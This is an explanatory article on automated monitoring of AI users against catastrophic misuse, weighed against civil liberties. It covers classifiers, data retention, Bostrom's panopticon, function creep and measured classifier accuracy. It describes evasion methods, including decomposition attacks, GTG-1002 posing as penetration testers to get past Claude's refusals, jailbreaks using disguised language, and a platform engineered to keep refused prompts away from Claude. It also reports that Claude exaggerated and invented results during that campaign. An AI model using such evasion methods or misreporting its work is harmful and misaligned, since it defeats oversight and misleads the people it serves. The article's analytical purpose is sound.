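# Automated monitoring of AI users to prevent catastrophic misuse, and its costs to civil liberties

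## What is proposed, and what it is compared with

Automated monitoring of AI users uses software to check what people type into an AI system, and what the system produces in reply, for signs of misuse. People review only what the software flags, if they review anything at all. Companies that sell access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already run such monitoring. They use it against spam and fraud, and also against catastrophic misuse, which means using AI to work towards mass-casualty weapons or attacks of comparable scale. Some writers have discussed automated monitoring on a far larger scale to prevent catastrophic misuse.

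Automated monitoring harms civil liberties because software that looks for a handful of dangerous people has to process everyone else's conversations too. This gives the company or agency that runs the software and sets its rules (its operator) a view into what all users ask. The obvious comparison is with the way states have long watched people, using officers who pick a suspect, listen and write reports.

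### One message through the system

Suppose a graduate student asks a chatbot which conditions make a bacterial culture grow faster. This is an ordinary question, but very occasionally it might come from someone who wants to make a weapon, and no one could tell the two apart from the wording alone.

First, a classifier checks the exchange in real time. A classifier is a model that sorts messages or conversations into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, the company's language model, each prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation. Several run at once during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, for example, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that shapes its replies, to steer the answer away from harm. In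 a narrow set of cases, the system stops the answer entirely.

Many monitors produce a number, and the operator decides how high is too high. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, break a monitor into three parts: its view (how much of the exchange it receives), its cadence (at which messages it runs) and a scoring function that gives each of those messages a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their tests. The operator picks a threshold θ. A flag, the signal that a conversation or account may involve misuse, goes up at the first message whose score reaches it:

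t* = min{t ∈ C : σₜ ≥ θ}

Here C is the set of messages that the monitor scores and σₜ is the score at message t. A lower threshold θ catches more misuse but also sends more harmless conversations to review, so the choice of θ depends partly on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle.

After the reply, the exchange normally goes into a log. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some business customers instead have zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing, apart from stated exceptions. For example, if a classifier marks an image as possible child sexual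 abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, whatever the customer's agreement says.

The main reason to store anything is the next stage, analysis across conversations. Someone who expects a classifier to block a request can split it into smaller ones, which Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack. The harmful examples in their benchmark split a goal into between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven, none of which would achieve the goal alone. If the student's question were the third of seven, a check on that message alone would probably find nothing. For some risks, including cyberattacks, Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to look for patterns across an account.

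At this stage, monitoring conflicts directly with zero data retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* traces the conflict to June 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of traffic on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In August, OpenAI offered businesses an alternative called Private Safety Processing, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems search for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer holds. Anthropic announced a similar design on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why both companies look across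 interactions: the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once will miss it. These are the companies' own descriptions of systems that they were still testing or had yet to release.

A flag also has to arrive in time. Pramod and colleagues work through a simulated case in which an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as email) drafts a message to steal passwords at step 14 and commits to sending it at step 25. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at step 68. A flag at step 1 would interrupt work that was not yet harmful, while a flag at step 71 would come after the data had been sent.

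A person may first see the student's words at the review stage, and companies differ on who that person is. Anthropic's 2025 account describes both automated systems and human review by the company. Under its newer arrangement for businesses, flags go to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. Under OpenAI's design, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the customer, even though its own staff cannot read the flagged text. If it does act, the customer can choose to hand over the content in order to appeal.

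In the last step, the provider decides what action to take, if any. It may warn the user, suspend or close the account, or, in rare cases, make a referral, which is a report of the user to the police or another authority on the provider's own initiative. Anthropic reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures cover violations of every kind, so they indicate the volume of enforcement but not the number of cases of catastrophic misuse.

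A false positive is a flag on someone who was not doing what the system looks for, such as the student if she only wanted a result for her thesis. Recall is the share of real misuse that the system flags. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real misuse. The base rate is the share of all users who are engaged in the misuse sought. Suppose 20 people in a million are planning an attack, and the system flags 15 of them along with 1,485 others. Its recall is 75 per cent and its precision is 1 per cent. Test sets hide this gap because researchers fill them with harmful cases. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that depend on how common misuse is, and report recall when fewer than 10 per cent of harmless exchanges are flagged.

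### Three proposals of rising reach

The system that handled the student's question is an example of the most modest proposal, in which a provider monitors the use of its own model. This monitoring covers only the provider's own service. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the company that released it has no traffic to monitor.

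A second proposal would move monitoring to cloud computing, the rented machines on which much AI runs. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that controls on a single model become less effective as more capability comes from what people add afterwards, such as tools or extra computation during use. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If extra computation narrows the gap between open and proprietary models, a malicious user can choose an open one and avoid having to defeat a proprietary model's safeguards. The remedies they list include "cloud governance", which means governing how frontier models and systems are deployed in the cloud. They concede that some practical, legal and technical barriers to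 their proposals may be insurmountable.

Monitoring by cloud companies could cover dangerous customers who rent machines but never deal with a model provider. How intrusive it would be depends on what the cloud company examines, since billing records and patterns of computing load reveal much less than prompts. Someone who owns enough hardware would escape it entirely. Anthropic's arrangement for businesses also runs through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it belongs to the provider-level proposal because Anthropic operates the detection, even though the cloud account holds the customer's data.

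The broadest proposal is to monitor people in general, wherever they are and whether or not they use AI. Its best-known statement is a philosophical thought experiment.

### The vulnerable world and the panopticon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

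Nick Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines a world where anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery. Banning the materials would fail because they are everywhere. Deterrence would stop most people, but not the small group he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, and if each of them could destroy a city, civilisation would not last.

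The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently exits the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do what is illegal, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of it.
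2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors follow their own perceived interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He includes disasters short of extinction because he thinks they could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He regards it as an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it holds none. Critics dispute his premises.

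Bostrom argues that the general remedy for dangers of the easy-nukes type is to change the first feature, so that states watch citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare mass destruction. He illustrates an intense version in a vignette, "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate, a note explains) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The device continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI algorithms classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time. If they detect something suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names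 until an investigation needs them. Other software and other people monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that continuously monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

In the first stage of the design, machines process everything and no person chooses whom to watch. Once something is flagged, the design depends on human judgement and ordinary police force. The student's chatbot question and the tag-wearer's hand movements go through much the same process, in which a classifier raises a flag, a reviewer assesses it and action follows. But the action against the student can be to close the conversation, while the tag-wearer faces an officer with powers of arrest.

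Bostrom also explains why one might build such a system before any black ball appears. The warning could be as short as hours or days, while construction would take years, so a state might develop the capacity and leave it mostly unused. He grants that keeping a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" on standby carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way, and he suggests reducing the risk by designing the system to require the consent of several independent parties before it operates.

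Bostrom calls his argument a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says little about the objections and does not judge the balance, so the paper is not a recommendation, although Futurism told its readers that he "suggests we lean into mass government surveillance". He does write that this reason should make the evaluation more favourable than it otherwise would have been. For practical purposes he points first to narrower steps, such as tracking key biological materials and monitoring scientists within labs. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could offer DNA synthesis as a service so that people need not own the machines, which is much closer to a provider monitoring its own model than to the freedom tag.

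### The human comparison

In human-run surveillance, people choose the targets, read the material and judge it, even if computers collect it. A case typically starts when an officer decides that a particular person deserves attention, perhaps because of a tip or out of prejudice, and in some legal systems a judge has to agree. Colleagues then open the person's letters, listen to their calls or recruit a neighbour, and someone reports the findings to a superior. The labour this takes limits how many people a state can watch closely. The employees involved know what they did and may later refuse to continue, leak or testify, but they can also gossip, bear grudges and misread what they hear. In Bostrom's easy-nukes story, the authorities use these older methods, including well-rewarded informants and frequent police raids on homes, alongside continuous digital monitoring, whereas his panopticon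 uses sensors instead of informants but still relies on human officers.

Four points of comparison matter at every stage, from the first check to the final action. One is the operator's accountability, meaning who can find out what the watchers did and make them answer for it. An inquiry can question an officer who opened a file, but it is unclear whether questioning the person who set an automated system's threshold would be as effective.

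To assess false positives, one has to ask how many innocent people each method flags, what happens to them, and whether anyone discovers the mistake. Bostrom supposes that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, a precision of about 1 per cent. What precision should people accept when no city has been destroyed and the penalty is a closed account or a police visit?

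Central control depends on how many people must cooperate before the operator can use the system against critics or rivals, and on whether any of them can refuse. Entrenchment means that nobody can any longer remove or overrule those who control a system. One way this could happen is function creep, the spread of a monitoring system from the purpose that justified it to others. For entrenchment, the question is which kind of monitoring a society could more easily dismantle once it no longer wanted it.

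## Deciding what to watch for, and whether watching is needed

The easiest monitoring system to dismantle is one that nobody has built, so a designer should start by asking whether to build it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may interfere with private life only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". The Convention binds states and not AI companies, but a designer in either place can apply a similar test. Monitoring passes only if:

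1. the designer can name the harm precisely enough for an outsider to tell what falls outside it;
2. there is evidence that users attempt it;
3. there is reason to think that monitoring would stop some of them, and not merely send them to another service;
4. no less intrusive measure would do as well.

The evidence of attempts is strongest for cyberattacks and more ambiguous for biological weapons.

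### What providers have found

The most detailed case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a hacking operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

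The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software. They built a framework around it that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the systems behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

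Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop this attack, and a check on single messages would probably have missed it too. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The case supports monitoring activity across a whole account.

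The case is weaker evidence that monitoring prevents attacks, because the hackers had already entered some networks. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, and its report contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that outsiders could use to check the attribution. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to verify everything. The case shows that a capable group will run a large cyber operation through a monitored service, but the operation was espionage, not an attack with mass casualties, so we can only infer that somebody might do the same against a power grid.

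Other groups have since copied the method. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and staff investigations. About two-thirds of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but found that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Models have improved since then.

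The cases involving biological weapons are much harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could contribute to either a weapon or a medicine. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity, and then to select the most harmful variants in live animals. Such work can lead to vaccines. Anthropic investigated further because the research would take place at a military institute. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised the scientists' location and used a zero-data-retention service to hide what they wrote.

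Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. But in Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the former US defence official Andrew Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research.

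Anthropic still worries because it thinks a sophisticated weapons programme would hide its purpose, even from its own staff. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. This is plausible, but it means that harmless-looking work can never clear a researcher of suspicion, so the claim that monitoring is necessary is very hard to disprove.

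### Disputes over Bostrom's premises

Bostrom's argument for surveillance concerns technologies that may not exist yet, so it does not depend on what users attempt today. His critics have therefore focused on his premises.

Some doubt that enough people want mass death to make monitoring necessary. Terrorists often want something else, such as territory, and a government can sometimes bargain with them. Groups that want destruction for its own sake are rarer and probably less competent. Bostrom answers, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, that human character varies so much that some residual fraction of people will choose any act, however immoral or self-defeating. His figure of one in a million would mean about 8,000 people worldwide. But these people are dangerous only if they also have the means. If one in a thousand of them could make a weapon,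 there would be eight to find. The need for monitoring therefore depends a lot on whether AI raises that share.

AI might not raise the risk of catastrophe by much, because knowledge is only one of the obstacles. Unlike Bostrom's easy nukes, a pathogen requires samples, equipment and practical skill. In another case Anthropic describes, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu that could spread among mammals. The researcher's group probably had the virus already. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical.

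But that researcher was using older, weaker models. In a third case, a user had the newer Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design and dosing. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly unable to give meaningful help with dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. Materials and laboratory skill are still scarce, but the argument that models know too little is getting weaker.

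Critics also point to defences such as vaccines and protective equipment, which reduce the danger without watching anyone. Bostrom's defenders reply that a technology that vaccines could contain would not count as a black ball. This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether any real technology qualifies. Their more useful point in practice is that an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a defence has to be in place almost everywhere beforehand.

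Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* makes two additions to Bostrom's framework that also weaken the case for mass surveillance. One is a proposal that researchers map possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that governments can find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. Ćirković expects critics to call this too complex, and puts the burden of proof on them. But an attacker could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies, so somebody would have to guard it.

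Ćirković also thinks that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation, changes in size. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, for example, the physicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković suggests that expanded surveillance could also add to the residual, even if its operators mean well.

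A novel cannot show how often this happens, but we can calculate how large the effect would have to be for monitoring to increase the danger. If monitoring stops a share r of would-be attackers but multiplies their number by g, the number who get through changes by a factor of g(1 − r). Assuming all attackers are equally dangerous, monitoring makes things worse once g exceeds 1/(1 − r). A system that stops three-quarters of attackers would do so only if it more than quadrupled their number, while one that stops a tenth would do so if it increased their number by more than about 11 per cent.

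### Where blocked users go

Even if the threat is real, monitoring does little against someone who can do the same work elsewhere. The platform in the chikungunya case used a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. The platform's developers later wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. A cell in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software had already built an offline toolkit that did not need Claude. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and attackers may use different AI models at different stages.

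No provider monitors an open-weight model running on a user's own hardware. People who plan carefully enough to worry about monitoring are also the most likely to switch to such a model.

Pushing people towards other models can still be worthwhile if those models are worse. The bird-flu researcher stayed on Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. The benefit of monitoring against a determined user is therefore roughly the gap in ability between the best monitored model and the best unmonitored one. If open-weight models catch up, that benefit shrinks, while everyone else loses as much privacy as before. A designer should reassess whether monitoring is needed whenever the gap changes.

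### Less intrusive measures

Four alternatives would each do part of the job.

| Measure | What it can stop | What gets past it | What it reveals about users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal by the model | Open requests for dangerous help | Disguised or divided requests | Almost nothing, since nobody has to read or keep the conversation |
| Verified access | Anonymous use of the most dangerous abilities | Stolen credentials, and approved users with bad aims | Identity and affiliation of people who apply |
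| Identity checks by cloud providers | Anonymous renting of computing power | False identities, and people with their own hardware | Identity of every customer who has to pass the check |
| Screening of DNA orders | Purchase of dangerous genetic material | Samples that people already have, and all cyberattacks | What each customer orders |

Refusal intrudes least on users' privacy, so a provider should use it wherever it works. It works badly when the harm lies outside the conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic found a company running more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that advertised themselves as fully human. The instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. GTG-1002 similarly hid its purpose by claiming to be testing defences.

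Verified access means a provider offers certain capabilities only to people who have shown who they are and why they need them. Anthropic came to favour it for advanced biology after two cases involving venoms and toxins, in which its classifier let most of the work through. The company had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but the researchers in both cases were studying new compounds that could become either drugs or poisons. Since a classifier cannot reliably detect intent in such work, Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Weber also wants to restrict these capabilities to trusted researchers.

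This approach leaves ordinary users anonymous and puts the burden on the few who want the riskiest abilities. It would also have required GTG-1002 to prove that it was a security firm. But it would shut out some honest researchers who have no recognised institution, and credentials can be stolen or belong to someone who will misuse them. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters hacking group used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a Biopreparat scientist would have had a genuine institutional post. Anthropic wants to retain data as well as verify users so that it can catch such misuse, although its business customers had recently objected to this.

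Cloud providers could also verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Goemans and colleagues report that critics say this conflicts with other rules, including privacy rules. The same researchers also describe more selective monitoring, in which software keeps and inspects particular logs only after a high-precision signal of a specific misuse, such as pathogen development. An unusual surge in computing could strengthen the signal, and a verified customer's legitimate purpose could offer an innocent explanation for it. Nobody has yet studied in depth whether this is feasible. Customers who run their own models on rented machines might need confidential computing, which uses hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner during processing.

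DNA screening happens when a design is about to become physical material. Companies that make DNA to order can check the requested sequence and the buyer, whichever AI model the buyer consulted, so screening also covers users of open-weight models. Goemans and colleagues note that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. The requirement doesn't cover anyone without federal funding. Screening would also have done little about the bird-flu researcher, whose group probably had virus samples already.

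Refusal, verified access and DNA screening together address much of the biological danger while exposing few people's conversations. A provider that wants to monitor every account for biological misuse should therefore have to show what these measures miss. Monitoring across accounts is easier to justify for cyberattacks, because they need no physical material that a supplier could screen and GTG-1002 got past refusal. The population-wide surveillance in Bostrom's thought experiment is not justified at present, because the evidence concerns people who misuse particular services and governments have not exhausted the narrower measures.

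### How a list of harms grows

Function creep can undo a careful decision about what to watch for. This happened at the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. In 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church described how the agency had searched international messages for the names of Americans on a "watch list". In the early 1960s the list concerned travel to Cuba. Other agencies then added names for other reasons, including threats to the president, drug trafficking and, from 1967, protest against the Vietnam War. The list eventually held more than a thousand Americans. Machines helped to select the messages, but officials chose the names and analysts read the results.

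An automated filter in Britain was also put to a second use. The telecoms company BT introduced Cleanfeed in 2004 to check the web addresses that customers requested against a list of pages showing child sexual abuse. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that indexed pirated films. The judge agreed in *Twentieth Century Fox v BT*, partly because BT already had the technical means to do so and was using them for another purpose.

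Analysts had more messages to read for every name added to the American watch list, which put some limit on its growth, whereas adding a website to an automated filter takes hardly any labour. But BT could contest the filter's extension in open court, while the watch list grew in secret for years. An automated system whose categories are public may be easier to limit than a human one that outsiders cannot inspect.

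AI providers already monitor for much more than catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (covertly training a rival model on Claude's answers). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes bans on two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. The subject was political argument, though the people behind the accounts hid their identities.

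A broad list of misuses to watch for protects civil liberties by letting a provider act against tools that governments build to track dissidents. It can also lead the provider from minor cases to serious ones. For example, the account behind the orthopoxvirus application shared internet proxies with a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

The drawback is that people come under scrutiny for reasons far removed from mass death. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from places where it does not offer the service, without finding that they were building a weapon. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says such early insight could support advocacy, policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. These uses go well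 beyond keeping Claude from helping to make a weapon.

The distillation inquiry also exposed people who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had been passing its own customers' requests to Claude, with nothing to show them this was happening. One engineer, who believed they were using Moonshot's model, revealed internal code and working passwords from several large companies. Moonshot caused the exposure, but Anthropic's investigators saw the material because they were protecting the company's technology.

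A provider can treat the harms on its list differently. It can have the model refuse to write a fraudulent email and not store the conversation, while reserving long retention, analysis across accounts and human reading for a short list of catastrophic harms. Monitoring for threats of ordinary violence would need a separate justification, because the danger is to particular people and may be immediate. Anyone who wanted to add a harm to the short list would have to show publicly that it passes the same four-part test as the harms already there. A warrant that names the suspected crime limits human investigators in a similar way, since they must go back to a judge to look for something else.

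## Detecting misuse: methods and measured accuracy

Once a provider has a short list of catastrophic harms, it needs software to recognise them in ordinary text at a reasonable cost. The cheapest detector is a classifier that scores every user message together with the model's reply, while the model is still writing. A larger model that reasons about a written policy costs more, so a provider may run it on only part of its traffic. Linking many conversations or accounts is the most demanding method, because the provider also has to store information about each conversation.

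### A classifier on every exchange

To guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic trains classifiers on synthetic examples that it generates from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. Under these rules, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

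The first version, from 2025, checked the user's message and Claude's reply separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Attackers could still scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have Claude answer in disguised language that looked innocent without the question. Such tricks also made Claude less capable. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one trick and 32 per cent with another.

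Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that they and others at Anthropic built in response. It reads the reply together with the question, and it works in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes anyway as it writes each token:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights learned in training and b is a constant. A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The system averages z over recent tokens so that one odd word does not set it off. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed a. In the paper's worked example, the probe needs about one twenty-thousandth of the arithmetic of a small separate classifier.

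If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scores the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination does better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe can also be oversensitive without annoying users, since its flags only trigger a second check.

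Anthropic ran this system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. Anthropic also paid people to try to jailbreak the system, a practice called red-teaming. These red-teamers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares the final system with its predecessors in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

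| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Question and reply read together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large, but refusals fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original classifiers, which it had reported as adding 0.38 percentage points to refusals. The rate is about a third lower than that of the last-generation system in the table, and both intermediate versions refused less often than the final one.

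Anthropic also describes the 0.05 per cent as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every refused query. False positives, meaning harmless queries that the system would have refused, were therefore at most one query in 2,000. The figure does not measure recall, since a classifier that refused nothing would have an even lower rate.

The evidence on jailbreaks is also limited, despite 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The final system's rate is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the previous generation's measured rate. No tester found a universal jailbreak (one that worked on all eight questions) for the final system. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without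 the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Accuracy depends on who is asking

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes pre-release tests of earlier classifiers. Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of them. They blocked only 64.6 and 72.3 per cent of the questions in two existing collections on hazardous biology. Anthropic did not expect them to block everything in these collections, because the compilers had left out the most dangerous questions. The 99.7 per cent figure is therefore more relevant, but it covers only 25 questions and jailbreaks that Anthropic already knew.

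The same report shows that this protection can block legitimate specialist questions. To test how fast it could respond to new jailbreaks, Anthropic generated variations on reported ones and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent, but the share of harmless biology questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, that were wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. This was a different classifier from the one that refused 0.05 per cent of live queries, but the gap is so wide that operators should report error rates for the groups most likely to trigger a flag as well as for all users.

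Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company at first deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. When the classifier flagged a query, a less capable model answered it, so people asking about their symptoms or lab results also got the weaker model. In August, after staff had rewritten the constitution and retrained the classifier, the number of queries sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model.

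The designers build in a "safety margin" by having the classifier block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Cybersecurity needs this margin because attackers and defenders often do the same things. For example, a company may hire someone to break into its own network. Anthropic acknowledges that this differs from a crime only in context, namely who is doing the work and whether they have permission. A classifier that receives only the conversation cannot check either.

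Developers complained about the interventions, and the founder of one company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Commercial pressure can therefore reduce false positives, at least for customers who can go elsewhere. But with Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic widened the safety margin for cyber requests again because the model was more capable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so results from testing a model with them on can go out of date. A published error rate therefore applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested, which may not be the one users encounter.

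### A model that reasons over a written policy

Changing the rules a trained classifier applies means retraining it. An operator can instead give a language model the written policy along with the text and ask it to reason about whether the text breaks the rules. The operator can then change the policy by editing a document, and a reviewer can read the model's reasoning. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

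OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests two models on several policies at once, and counts an answer as correct only if the model applies every policy correctly to the text. The larger model was correct 46.3 per cent of the time, and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. OpenAI's internal system, Safety Reasoner, reached 52.2 per cent, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model, 43.2 per cent in its reasoning mode.

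The test is strict, so a model can score low even if it usually applies each policy correctly. If there were ten policies and mistakes on each were independent, a model that applied each policy correctly 92.6 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 46 per cent of the time. The report does not give the number of policies OpenAI used or the models' accuracy on each, so we cannot work out how often the models would wrongly flag someone.

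OpenAI also gives F1 scores on two older sets of moderation examples. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

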